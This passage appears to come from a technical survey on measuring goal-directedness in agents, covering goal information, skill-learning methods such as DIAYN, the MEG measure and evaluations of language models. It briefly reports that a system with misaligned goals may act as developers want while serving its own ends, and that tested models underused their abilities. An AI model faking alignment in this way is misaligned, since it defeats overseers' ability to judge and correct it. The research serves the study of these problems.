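Suppose the obedient robot's goal information and empowerment are both 2 bits, and a tester using decoders estimates them at 1.9 and 1.6 bits, respectively. Both estimates are lower bounds, so they are consistent with empowerment being an upper bound on goal information. The empowerment estimate is lower because the decoder for actions was worse than the decoder for goals.

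When estimated goal information exceeds estimated empowerment, the tester has usually underestimated empowerment or used the open-loop version for an agent that reacts to what it sees. A lower bound on goal information is also a lower bound on closed-loop empowerment, so the tester can raise the empowerment estimate to 1.9 bits. An empowerment estimate above the goal information estimate doesn't confirm the inequality, because the true goal information could be higher than its estimate.

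A valid comparison needs a lower bound on goal information and an upper bound on empowerment. The simplest upper bound is the logarithm of the number of possible outcomes, which is 2 bits for four rooms. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give another that also covers reactive agents. An agent that takes T actions, each from a set of m, has at most T log₂ m bits of closed-loop empowerment. Neither bound accounts for noise, so both may be far too high. If the tester knows the transition probabilities, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm gives a tighter upper bound. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues knew these probabilities exactly in their 50,000 simulated situations, and they checked the capacity for the first 150 with a second, independent program.

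Estimating the transition probabilities from trial runs introduces the same bias as counting goals. Suppose each of 50 actions sends the agent to one of the same 50 states with equal probability. After 20 trials of each action, the estimated capacity will typically be at least 1.6 bits, although the true capacity is zero. A ceiling estimated this way could be too high to reveal that the mutual information estimate is also inflated.

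If a reliable lower bound on goal information exceeds a valid upper bound on empowerment, the test violates one of the theorem's assumptions. The goal may have affected the outcome other than through the agent's actions, as when the porter overhears the command, or the tester may have left out some of the agent's actions.

### Changing the goal input directly

A tester who only wants to know whether an agent uses its goal can change the goal input and see whether performance drops. Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues (2026) did this in *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* with agents that receive the goal as a direction and a distance. Both are measured on a learned map that puts places close together if it is easy to get from one to the other, so the direction can lead around a wall.

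They tested three trained policies for a simulated wheeled robot in a U-shaped maze, with 42 pairs of starting points and goals and four initial headings. With the correct direction, the robot reached its goal in 45.8% of trials. When they reversed only the direction, the success rate fell to 0.2%, or about one in 504 trials. Directions that belonged to a different goal, pointed sideways or were set to zero also reduced success substantially. In a second task, where a robot pushed a puck to a target, reversing the direction cut the success rate from 35.9% to 2.9%. The robot still often touched the puck but seldom moved it to the target.

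At these rates, if a tester reversed the direction in a random half of the maze trials, success or failure alone would carry roughly 0.27 bits of information about whether the direction was correct. The full path could carry more, up to 1 bit.

Because the experiment changed only the direction and kept the distance the same, it shows that this part of the goal input affects what the robot achieves. A fall in success doesn't show where the robot went instead, since an unfamiliar input can disrupt a policy without steering it anywhere in particular. To distinguish steering from disruption, the tester would also have to record the robot's final position and check whether it changes predictably with the direction.

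## Training agents to maximise goal information

Designers can use goal information as a training objective as well as a test. They train a decoder to identify the goal from the outcome and, alongside it, train the agent to produce outcomes that the decoder can identify correctly. When a person defines the goals, the agent has to bring about the right outcome for each one, whereas an agent that defines its own can attach any behaviour to any goal label.

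### Skills with invented labels

A *skill* is a way of behaving that the agent selects with a label z, such as a number from 1 to 30. Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, trained skills by repeating four steps:

1. Draw a label z from a distribution p(z).
2. Follow the policy for that label until it ends in some state s'.
3. Update the decoder so that q(z|s'), the probability it gives to z after s', goes up.
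4. Update the policy by reinforcement learning, with log₂ q(z|s') − log₂ p(z) as the reward.

Averaged over episodes, this reward is Barber and Agakov's lower bound on I(Z;S'|s), the information that the final state carries about the label.

Suppose a robot in the hub has four equally likely labels. At the start of training, label 3 happens to lead to the west room 40% of the time and to each of the other three rooms 20% of the time, while the other labels lead to all four rooms equally often. A well-trained decoder gives label 3 a probability of 35% in the west room and 21% in the others. Under label 3, the reward is about 0.48 bits in the west room and −0.25 bits elsewhere, so the robot learns to go west more often when given that label. This makes the decoder more confident and increases the reward, until label 3 consistently leads to the west room. If label 3 had happened to favour a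 different room at the start, it would have come to lead there instead.

Gregor and colleagues gave an agent 30 equally likely labels in a grid where random pushes followed 20% of its steps. The agent learned to go to a different small area for each label. A second version of their method treats the agent's individual actions as the message, instead of labels, and trains a network to infer them using where the episode ended. In a 25 × 25 grid divided into four rooms, with 25 steps per episode, this version reached 6.0 nats, which corresponds to about 403 distinguishable end states. With random pushes added to this grid, an agent that watched its position could reliably reach about 46 states, compared with about 5 for an agent that fixed its actions in advance.

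The four-step loop can discourage exploration. Suppose labels 1 and 4 both lead to the north room, label 2 to the south room and label 3 to the west room, which gives 1.5 bits of information. Sending label 4 to the east room would raise this to 2 bits. But the decoder has never seen the robot in the east room, so it assigns all four labels equal probability there, and the reward is zero. In the north room, label 4 has a probability of 1/2 and the reward is 1 bit, so the robot keeps going north. Gregor and colleagues noticed this problem and also found that the loop failed with neural networks unless they held the reward fixed for a while as the policy learned.

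*Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) introduced DIAYN, which changes the earlier method in three ways. The decoder uses every state in the episode instead of only the last one. The agent receives a bonus for acting randomly, which pushes skills apart because a random skill stays recognisable only if it is far from the others. Finally, all labels stay equally likely throughout training. When the agent also learns the label distribution p(z), as in the earlier method, it favours labels that are already easy to recognise, and those labels then get most of the practice. With 50 labels, learning p(z) cut the effective number of skills, e^H(Z) with the entropy in nats, by a factor of about ten.

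"Diversity Is All You Need" tested its method, DIAYN, on simulated robots that received no reward for any task. The half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds and to do flips. A one-legged hopper learned to balance, hop and dive. Some of the hopper's skills scored at least 1,000 on the standard hopping benchmark, where algorithms trained on the benchmark's own reward typically score 1,000 to 3,000. The ant, a four-legged robot, learned to walk in many curves, but none of its skills went straight ahead.

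The objective does not fully determine which skills an agent learns, even apart from harmless swaps of their invented labels. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that, with two skills on a square grid and no randomness bonus, one optimal solution assigns the top half to one skill and the bottom half to the other. A split into left and right halves is equally good, since both splits give 1 bit of mutual information.

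This freedom becomes a problem when the easiest differences to produce are useless. Božić, Tadić and Nikolić (2022), in *Intrinsically motivated option learning*, repeated the DIAYN experiments with 50 skills. They reproduced the results for the hopper, but none of the half-cheetah's skills was useful. The robot held a different fixed pose for each label, sometimes lying on its back, and the decoder identified the skills from these poses. Božić and colleagues point out that a hopper's episode ends when it falls, so it has to stay upright to produce recognisable states. The half-cheetah's episode continues after a fall, and its state consists of 17 numbers, which allows many distinguishable poses.

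Restricting the outcome variable is one remedy. For a task in which the ant robot had to visit five waypoints in order, Eysenbach and colleagues let the decoder see only the robot's centre of mass. Skills then had to differ in where they took the robot, and the robot did better on the task. This approach requires the designer to know in advance that location matters.

### Goals given as images

When someone else sets the goals, the agent has to match them as well as make them recognisable. *Unsupervised Control Through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards* presents DISCERN, a method for goals that are camera images. Comparing images pixel by pixel would give a poor reward, because a change in lighting can alter the pixels more than moving an object does. DISCERN therefore learns its own measure of similarity.

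A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, scaled so that identical images have a similarity of 1 and no pair can exceed that. After each episode, the decoder compares the final image with the goal image and K decoys, which are other images from the agent's past. It gives the goal the probability

exp(βℓ_g) / [exp(βℓ_g) + Σ exp(βℓ_k)],

where ℓ_g is the similarity between the final image and the goal, ℓ_k is the similarity to decoy k, and β is K + 1. With three decoys, a similarity of 0.9 to the goal and 0.2 to each decoy gives a probability of about 85%. Training adjusts the embedding to raise this probability. The agent's reward is ℓ_g itself, or zero if ℓ_g is negative, because this was less noisy than the logarithm of the probability.

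The shared embedding makes it hard for the decoder to learn a scrambled pairing of goals and final states. Suppose a robot goes to the east room whenever its goal is a picture of the north room. The picture of the east room has a similarity of 1 to the robot's final view, so if that picture is among the decoys, the decoder must assign it at least as high a probability as the real goal. DISCERN also replaces some goals in hindsight with images from near the end of the episode and gives the agent the full reward of 1 for them, which trains it to treat being in the pictured place as reaching the goal.

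The learned similarity can ignore things the agent doesn't control. If a goal image shows a passing object, the agent can't make it reappear, so the object doesn't help the decoder recognise the goal. The DISCERN agents learned to reach a variety of image goals in Atari games, simulated control tasks and the three-dimensional environment DeepMind Lab, without any reward from the environments.

DISCERN draws its training goals evenly from a store of past images, so the places that appear most often in the store dominate training. *Skew-Fit* addresses this by favouring rare states. It proposes goals using a generative model of the states the agent has visited, and repeatedly shifts that model toward a uniform distribution. Suppose an agent has spent 64% of its time in one room, 16% in each of two others and 4% in the fourth. Drawing goals in proportion to the square roots of these shares would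 select the fourth room 11% of the time and raise the entropy of the goals from 1.44 to 1.84 bits. As the agent practises reaching the rare room, it visits it more often, so the next round starts from a more even distribution.

Under certain regularity conditions, *Skew-Fit* converges to a uniform distribution over all valid states, even if the designer doesn't know beforehand which states are valid. In the main demonstration, a real robot learned to open a door from camera images, with no hand-written reward.

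*Hierarchical Empowerment* argues that optimising H(G) and H(G|S') separately, as *Skew-Fit* does, may fail in more random environments. Suppose a screen in the room shows one of 16 pictures at random. A method that collects varied goals will include all 16 pictures, which adds 4 bits to H(G). But the agent can't control the screen, so the pictures also add 4 bits to H(G|S'), and the goal information stays the same. The agent then practises goals that it can reach only by luck.

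### A fixed decoder and the squared distance

A simpler way to tie goals to states is not to train the decoder at all. *Variational Empowerment as Representation Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning* shows that this leads to a reward that researchers had used for years. Suppose goals and states are points in the same d-dimensional space. The decoder always guesses that the goal was near the reached state s', with a normal distribution of fixed width σ:

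q(g|s') = (2πσ²)^(−d/2) exp(−‖g − s'‖² / 2σ²).

Its natural logarithm is

ln q(g|s') = −‖g − s'‖² / 2σ² − (d/2) ln(2πσ²).

Putting this into the lower bound on goal information gives

I(G;S'|s) ≥ H(G) − (d/2) ln(2πσ²) − E[‖G − S'‖²] / 2σ² nats.

With a fixed goal prior and a fixed σ, the agent can affect only the last term. Maximising the bound therefore means minimising the average squared distance between the goal and the reached state, which is a standard objective for goal-conditioned agents. Because distance is symmetric, centring the normal distribution on the state or on the goal gives the same objective.

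The four-room example shows how this removes the relabelling problem. Each room is 1 metre from the hub, σ² is 0.5, and the decoder's probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1 over the four rooms. An observer who finds the robot in the east room then assigns a probability of 78% to the command "east", 10% each to "north" and "south", and about 1% to "west". These probabilities don't depend on the robot's habits.

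| Robot | Average squared distance | Bound with a trained decoder | Bound with the fixed decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always obeys | 0 | 2 bits | 1.63 bits |
| Always goes one room clockwise | 2 | 2 bits | −1.25 bits |
| Always goes to the opposite room | 4 | 2 bits | −4.14 bits |

All three robots have 2 bits of goal information. A trained decoder would learn that the east room means "north" for the clockwise robot, and would give that robot the maximum score. The fixed decoder ties each label to its own state in advance, so only the obedient robot scores well.

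The resulting bound can be very loose. It also inherits any fault in the distance measure, which may count a state on the wrong side of a wall as close to the goal. But the reward doesn't change during training, which Choi and colleagues say is why ordinary goal-reaching methods are stable.

They also tested decoders with a few learned parameters. One keeps its guess centred on the reached state but learns a separate width for each direction. They used it with a simulated object that could move in two directions, one of which had strong random gusts. The decoder learned a width of 0.37 in the calm direction and 1.65 in the windy one. With these widths, the formula above penalises an error in the calm direction about 20 times as much as an equal error in the windy direction, so the agent concentrates on what it can control.

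Another decoder also learned where to centre its guess, by applying a linear transformation to observations that the researchers had scrambled. It recovered the two underlying directions of movement only up to rotation and reflection, so the agent's map of its world could be accurate but rotated or mirrored. Learning the centre therefore brings back part of the freedom to relabel, while learning the widths adjusts how much each error matters.

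### Learning which goals are achievable

With a fixed decoder, someone still has to choose the range of goals. *Hierarchical Empowerment* introduces a method, *goal-conditioned empowerment*, that makes this choice part of training. Goals are drawn uniformly from a box around the start state, and a second policy learns the box's position and size. The objective is the same lower bound, but H(G) now varies with the size of the box. A larger box increases H(G), while goals that the agent can't reach increase the average squared distance.

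Consider an agent on a line that can reach any point within 1 metre of its start. If goals lie up to w metres away on either side and w is greater than 1, the average squared miss is (w − 1)³/3w, and the part of the bound that depends on w is

ln(2w) − (w − 1)³ / 6σ²w.

With σ = 0.1, this is largest at w ≈ 1.14. The best range extends slightly past what the agent can reach, because the gain in entropy outweighs the penalty for small misses at the edge. A smaller σ increases that penalty and brings the best range closer to 1 metre.

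The method alternates between training the agent on goals inside and just outside the current box and adjusting the box to what the agent can achieve. Because the decoder is fixed, this works even at the start of training, when the agent ends up in much the same place whatever its goal. A trained decoder would assign all labels about equal probability there and give the agent little incentive to separate them, but the squared distance still rewards each step toward the assigned goal.

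In the main comparison, the agents first learned skills without rewards and then learned to use those skills to reach goals in a set area. Averaged over four training runs, goal-conditioned empowerment succeeded with both the ant and the half-cheetah, while a version of DIAYN with continuous labels failed with both. The DIAYN decoder's predictions did not narrow during training, which suggests that DIAYN's skills never specialised.

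Stacking several such agents extends the horizon. Each higher level acts by choosing a goal for the level below, so if every level makes n choices, k levels cover up to nᵏ steps. An ant agent with four levels learned to reach goals in an area of 800 × 800 units, compared with 4 × 4 in the original DIAYN task. Reaching the farthest goals took more than 13 minutes of movement. However, the method needs a model of the environment's transitions. It also doesn't work with goals such as images, because a box can grow only through connected regions of reachable states, and most combinations of pixels are impossible.

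### Larger skill sets and learned representations

Levy, Allievi and Konidaris (2025), in *Representation Learning and Skill Discovery with Empowerment*, returned to trained decoders and invented labels. They argue that earlier methods learned few skills because the decoder fits only the agent's current behaviour. For example, if the robot used label 4 to go to the unvisited east room, the information would rise from 1.5 to 2 bits, but the bound computed with the old decoder would not rise, so it is loose exactly where the agent could improve.

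Their decoder also receives the parameters of the policy being evaluated. The method can then evaluate a proposed set of skills with a decoder trained for that set, so the move to the east room would score the full 2 bits. A policy network has thousands of parameters, too many to feed into one decoder, so the method trains a separate decoder for each parameter and estimates how changing that parameter alone would affect the information.

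They compared the methods in a simple two-dimensional room and in rooms that the agent saw as 32 × 32 pixel images. Each skill lasted seven actions. The table shows the average lower bound on the mutual information between skills and final observations, in nats.

| Method | Room with coordinates | Room with images |
|---|---|---|
| Levy and colleagues' method | 8.0 | 5.7 |
| Same method, decoder without policy parameters | 4.1 | 2.1 |
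| Variational Intrinsic Control | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| DIAYN | −0.4 | −0.4 |

A value of 8.0 nats corresponds to about 2,980 distinct skills, roughly 49 times as many as 4.1 nats. Removing the policy parameters from the decoder's input cut the information in the first room by about half, which supports their explanation. The negative values are possible because a poor decoder can push the bound below zero, so part of the difference may come from how well each decoder measures the skills rather than the skills themselves.

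The same training also produced a *representation*, a short code that replaces the full observation as input to the policy. A code that merges different situations can reduce the agent's control. If an agent in the top left corner of a room receives the same code as one in the bottom right corner, both must use the same skills, and many of those skills will run into a wall. Levy and colleagues prove that no code gives higher average empowerment than one that keeps all the information in the observation that helps predict the next observation. Maximising empowerment therefore discourages codes that discard this information.

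When agents were later given goals in three of the image environments, those using the learned code reached their goals effectively, while those using a random, untrained code failed in every environment. Like goal-conditioned empowerment, the method needs a model of the environment. Its many decoders also require a lot of computation, which is partly why the test environments were simple.

### From skills to goals

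Skills with invented labels can be used to reach goals if something translates each goal into a label. Choi and colleagues proposed a test that uses the decoder for this. They give the decoder a target state, run the skill it associates with that state, and measure how far the result is from the target. They applied the test to DIAYN on a simulated humanoid robot, with and without replacing labels in hindsight with those the decoder infers from the final state.

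| Number of skills | Decoder's accuracy, without → with | Squared velocity error, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 92% → 95% | 0.52 → 0.31 |
| 20 | 77% → 92% | 0.32 → 0.18 |
| 200 | 34% → 77% | 0.21 → 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 10% → 76% | 0.33 → 1.57 |

The technique made skills easier to recognise in every row. With 10 or 20 skills, the robot also matched the target velocities better, but with 200 or 1,000 it matched them much worse. More recognisable skills therefore don't guarantee better performance on goals. A decoder can tell skills apart by posture, for example, which doesn't help a robot that has to move at a particular speed.

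Modirshanechi and colleagues worked out when a guarantee is possible. Let f assign a skill f(g) to each goal g. If f is deterministic, the skill is a function of the goal, and the outcome depends on the goal only through the skill. Goal information then equals the information between skills and outcomes, provided both are calculated with the same skill frequencies. But training normally draws all skills equally often, while in later use their frequencies depend on the goals and on f.

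The difference between the two quantities depends on how uneven the later use is. Let δ be the total variation distance between the later frequencies and equal use, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. If there are M possible outcomes and at most M skills, the information in training and the later goal information differ by at most

h(δ) + δ log₂[M²(M − 1)] bits.

Suppose a robot has learned one skill for each of the four rooms, which gives 2 bits. If f assigns every command to the matching skill, δ is zero and the goal information is also 2 bits. If f assigns the north skill to both "north" and "east", the robot uses the north skill half the time and never uses the east skill, so δ is 0.25 and the goal information falls to 1.5 bits. The loss is 0.5 bits, but the formula allows up to 2.2 bits, which is more than the original 2 bits, so it guarantees nothing here. Even with δ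 = 0.1, it allows a loss of about 1 bit.

Modirshanechi and colleagues conclude that adding skills may not help if the goals rarely call for them, and they suggest δ as a diagnostic. A designer who knows which goals are likely could account for them during training. The choice of f also affects success, because the formula limits only the loss of information, and swapping the skills assigned to different goals loses none. If f picks the best skill for each goal, the resulting policy is consistent, and goal information then guarantees a minimum success rate under the criteria of exact timing and persistent goals.

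This guarantee also holds only if training uses the outcome variable that matches the later goal criterion. For an opportunity window, that variable is the list of first visits, which existing skill-learning methods don't use. The closest variable they use is the full trajectory, which gives only a loose upper bound.

Modirshanechi and colleagues illustrate a mismatch with a set of skills that follow different paths to the same endpoint. The robot that visits a different room for each label and then returns to the hub has such a set. Training on whole trajectories gives it the maximum score, but if it later has to be in a particular room at the final step, no choice of f can help. Training on the final state would have rewarded the robot for staying in the rooms.

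## Comparison with other measures of goal-directedness

Goal information measures how much an agent's results depend on its assigned goal, which is narrower than the everyday sense of goal-directedness. Suppose a robot always ends up in the north room, whatever goal the operator assigns. If someone shuts the door, the robot opens it, and if someone locks it, the robot fetches the key. Most people would call this robot goal-directed, but its goal information is zero.

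### Agents with a goal of their own

Any agent tested with a single goal also scores zero, even a strong chess program that always plays to win.

One reply is that goal information has a different purpose, to test whether an agent responds to assigned goals. An operator who needs deliveries to four rooms can't rely on a robot that reaches only one of them, however well it does so, so zero is the right score.

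This reply is enough for an operator choosing a delivery robot, but not for someone who wants to know what an agent will do when it ignores its instructions, because a harmless machine that does nothing and a capable one with its own target both score zero. A high score isn't conclusive either. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, warn that a system with misaligned goals may behave as its developers want when this serves those goals. Its goal information could then be as high as that of a sincerely obedient system.

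A tester can sometimes detect an agent's own goal by varying the world instead of the command. For example, if a mouse is looking for cheese, the tester can put the cheese on the left or the right at random and treat its position as the goal. A mouse that always finds the cheese then scores 1 bit. But the tester has to guess in advance that the mouse is after cheese. The tester also has to record where the mouse goes, because if it eats every time, the fact that it ate doesn't show where the cheese was. This method doesn't work for the robot that always goes north, because its target never moves.

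### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox et al., 2024) introduces a measure that doesn't require commands, called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). It is based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. MEG compares two predictions of an agent's actions, one assuming that the agent is trying to maximise a particular utility function U and the other that it acts at random.

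The first prediction has to allow for agents that pursue a goal imperfectly. For every average utility that an agent could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues therefore take the most random policy that achieves it, which avoids assuming anything else about the agent. For a single decision, these policies have the form

π_β(a|s) = exp(β E[U|s,a]) / Σ exp(β E[U|s,b]),

where the sum runs over all available actions b. The number β sets how strongly the agent prefers better actions. At β = 0 it acts at random, and as β grows it takes the best action more and more reliably. A negative β describes an agent that prefers worse actions. For several decisions, the expected utility in the formula becomes a value that also takes later decisions into account.

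MEG is the advantage of the best of these predictions over a random guess:

MEG_U(π) = max E[ Σ ( log₂ π_β(a_t|s_t) − log₂ (1/m) ) ],

where the maximum runs over β, the sum over the agent's decisions, and m is the number of actions available at each decision. The average E is over the agent's actual behaviour.

MacDermott and colleagues' example is a mouse that can go left or right and moves toward the cheese 80% of the time. Its utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The best prediction has β = ln 2 and gives the correct direction a probability of 80%. The score is

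0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 1 ≈ 0.28 bits.

A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 1 bit, and one that picks a direction at random scores zero. The score is also zero for any utility function whose value the agent can't affect. Multiplying the utility function by any nonzero constant, even a negative one, doesn't change the score. An agent that always does the worst possible thing can therefore score as high as one that always does the best, although MacDermott and colleagues note that giving worse-than-random agents a negative score would fix this.

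If the tester doesn't know the utility function, the tester can take the maximum MEG over a class of utility functions, such as all functions of the final room. The tester then has to choose which variables the functions may depend on. For an agent that takes instructions, MacDermott and colleagues recommend including the instruction. They advise against including the agent's own actions, because every deterministic policy perfectly maximises some function of its own actions.

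They tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4 × 10 grid in which an agent has to get from the top left corner to the top right without falling off a cliff along the top row. Wind pushes the agent an extra square up 30% of the time. In one experiment, they extended the goal from one square to as many as four and calculated the MEG of an optimal policy for each size. They used a neural network to search for the unknown utility function.

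| Squares in the goal | MEG for the actual reward (nats) | MEG for the best utility function found (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A larger goal is easier to reach, so more policies do well and success is weaker evidence that the agent is pursuing the goal deliberately. This explains most of the fall in the first column. The scores in the other column stay high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, as if only those squares were goals. The search gives only a lower bound, which is why its result in the first row is below the score for the actual reward.

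In the other experiment, the agent acted at random some of the time. MEG for the actual reward was only 2.4 nats with 10% random actions and 0.2 nats with 50%. One likely reason for the sharp drop is that MEG is based on a model in which serious mistakes are rare, whereas these agents were as likely to act at random beside the cliff as anywhere else.

### Four robots compared

The two measures give different results for the robots in the hub. In the table, the operator names each of the four rooms equally often, and each door leads to a different room.

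| Robot | Goal information | MEG for reaching the named room | MEG for reaching the north room | MEG for the best function of command and room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always obeys | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Always goes north | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Picks a door at random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always goes one room clockwise | 2 | 0.42 | 0 | 2 |

The robot that always goes north counts as goal-directed under MEG if the tester considers a utility function that rewards going north. The obedient robot scores zero for that function, because it goes north only as often as a random robot would.

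The clockwise robot has a MEG of 0.42 bits for reaching the named room because it always avoids that room. This is lower than its goal information because knowing that it avoids the named room isn't enough to predict which of the other three it will choose. For this utility function, MEG equals the lower bound on goal information that Fano's inequality gives for a robot's success rate, so the robot that reaches the named room 70% of the time has a MEG of 0.64 bits.

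Every robot in the table except the random one gets a perfect score under its best function of command and room. For the clockwise robot, this function rewards going one room clockwise. Here MEG has the same weakness as goal information, since neither depends on whether the agent does what the operator meant.

In the hub, goal information is the difference between two versions of MEG. If the utility function can depend on both the command and the room, the highest score is 2 − H(S'|G,s). If it can depend only on the room, the highest score is 2 − H(S'|s). Subtracting the second from the first gives H(S'|s) − H(S'|G,s), which is goal information. Goal information measures the part of a robot's goal-directedness that a single fixed goal can't explain. A fixed goal fully explains the behavior of the robot that always goes north, so its goal information is zero.

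MEG requires more from the tester, who must be able to run other policies in the environment, and the calculation may be impractical for large problems. MEG also describes behaviour only in the situations tested. In the hub, a robot that would fetch a key to get to the north room gets the same score as one that can only drive north. The tester has to lock the door to tell them apart. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) proposes tests of this kind, which intervene on a system to find out whether it stores and stabilises information about a goal.

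### Can goal-directedness be objective?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective, because each one measures how well a formal model fits a system. In one of their examples, a mouse searches for cheese in a grid that contains none. Every strategy is then equally good, so MEG gives a score of zero whether the mouse is searching or wandering. A zero is reasonable if MEG measures evidence of goal-directedness, but it doesn't mean the mouse has no interest in cheese.

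It is harder to tell how specific a goal is. A mouse that eats cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese or any food. MEG can distinguish some such hypotheses. For the robot that always goes north, "reach the north room" scores 2 bits and "reach any room except the south one" scores only 0.42, because two other rooms would also satisfy the second goal. But MEG can't distinguish goals that favour the same actions throughout the test, such as reaching the north room and reaching the north room before noon. Goal information avoids this problem because the tester supplies the goals, but for the same reason it can't identify an agent's own goal.

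Rajcic and Søgaard also object to treating the rest of the world as if it had no goals. If two mice compete for the cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do. A mouse that moves away from the cheese might be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell. Modelling this requires assumptions about how each mouse reasons about the other, and the calculation quickly becomes too large.

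Some methods don't require a particular goal at all. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, ask whether a policy is more likely to come from optimising some reward than from picking a policy at random. Their score is the ratio

P(π | optimised for a random reward) / P(π | picked at random).

If both origins are equally likely beforehand, a classifier can estimate this ratio by learning to tell the two kinds of policy apart. A policy with a 90% probability of coming from optimisation, according to the classifier, scores 0.9/0.1 = 9. In tests on 10,000 small artificial environments, the most useful feature was whether the policy chose actions that left the agent where it was. Optimised policies did this less often. A robot with its own fixed goal can score well on this measure, because the tester never gives it a command.

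Xu and Rivera applied a similar idea to the language model LLaMA-2-7B. They fine-tuned some copies of the model with feedback on every token of an answer and others with feedback on only a few tokens, then trained a classifier to distinguish the two kinds by their internal activity. The classifier also worked on models fine-tuned on a different set of mathematics problems. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that this approach assumes that sparse feedback produces goal-directedness, so the classifier's success doesn't by itself confirm that it does.

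### Comparing success with the best achievable success

An agent can also be compared with the best possible agent in the same environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, define a competent agent by its failure rate δ relative to the best policy for each goal:

P(g | π, s) ≥ (1 − δ) max P(g | π', s),

where P(g | π, s) is the probability that the agent achieves goal g from start state s, and the maximum runs over all policies π'. The condition has to hold for every goal up to a certain *depth*, which is the number of subgoals that the agent has to complete in order. Goals can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine or find an engineer, and the best choice depends on which is more likely to succeed.

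Under this standard, a difficult environment doesn't count against the agent. The robot with the steering fault reaches the named room only half the time, but no policy could do better, so its δ is zero. The robot that reaches the named room 70% of the time despite perfect steering has a δ of 0.3. The robot that always goes north has a δ of 1, because it never reaches the other three rooms. The clockwise robot also has a δ of 1, even though it gets a perfect score on goal information.

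However, an agent can meet the standard without responding to its goal. If there is no deadline, the robot that tours all four rooms whatever the operator says has a δ of zero and goal information of zero. Its δ would rise above zero if the deadline were tight or if it had to stop at the goal.

Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that meets the standard for sufficiently deep goals must have learned how its environment works. A tester can recover the transition probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose the tester wants to know how often a faulty lift works. The agent can succeed either by pressing button A and then having at most k successful trips in 20 attempts, or by pressing button B and then having more than k. A perfect agent presses the button for the more likely result. If the lift works half the time, the agent presses B when k is 9 or less and A when k is 10 or more,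 so the tester can infer that the success rate is close to 50%.

For a goal depth n greater than 1, the error in a recovered probability P is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and a depth of 101, this is about 0.075. The result doesn't hold for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, because Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect policy for such goals doesn't determine any useful limits on the transition probabilities. In a one-move test like the four rooms, 2 bits of goal information are therefore no evidence that the robot has a model of the building.

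The original proof covers deterministic agents that observe the full state. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended it to agents that act randomly and see only part of the environment, if δ is below 1/2. This limit matters because an agent that tosses a coin between buttons A and B gets at least half the best possible success rate for every k. Its choice doesn't depend on the goal, so it carries no information about the goal and can't be used to learn about the lift.

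Cifuentes notes that an agent in a partially observed environment can achieve a goal without knowing that it has done so. For instance, the goal may refer to a room that the agent can't distinguish from the others. Cifuentes also points out that the proof relies on having no time limit, which makes a random walk an optimal way to visit the required states. A penalty for delay might make the result false.

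### Whether language models use their abilities

Even the best achievable success can be an unfair standard for an agent with limited abilities. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compared language models with what their own abilities should allow. Their score is

GD = (E[R] − E[R₀]) / (E[R_c] − E[R₀]),

where R is the agent's actual performance, R₀ is the performance of random actions, and R_c is the best performance possible with the agent's abilities. Suppose a model has to build a tall tower from two blocks. If random choices give an average height of 15 cm, full use of its abilities would give 17.5 cm, and it actually averages 16.5 cm, its score is 0.6. A model with weak abilities can still score 1 if it makes full use of them.

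The tests took place in a simulated world with three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. Models could measure a block as often as they liked, but each reading had a typical error of 10%. There were four tasks:

- build the tallest possible tower from two blocks after measuring them
- divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible
- build those towers as well, although 20% of actions went wrong at random and irrelevant text sometimes appeared
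- do all of this without knowing the heights in advance.

To estimate a model's abilities, Everitt and colleagues tested each part of a task separately. For the task of building the tallest tower, they asked the model to measure a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated an agent that makes errors of the same size and always picks the two blocks that seem tallest.

Most of the eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI tested in March and April 2025 fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. In one case, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score.

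The score reflected more than ability. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built specified towers almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but did no better than other models when they also had to work out which towers to build. The models' ranking was similar across all four tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash performed somewhat better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter.

These results depend on the assumption that a model tries harder on a small task than on a large one, so that the small task reveals its true ability. The models also needed a hint that their first idea for arranging the blocks might not be the best. The tested models are now outdated, so their ranking matters less than the method.

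The score concerns only the goal in the prompt, but it doesn't test whether the model responds to it. A program that always builds tall towers would score 1 on the first task without reading the instructions. To measure goal information, a tester could randomly ask for the tallest or the shortest tower and calculate how much the finished height reveals about the request.

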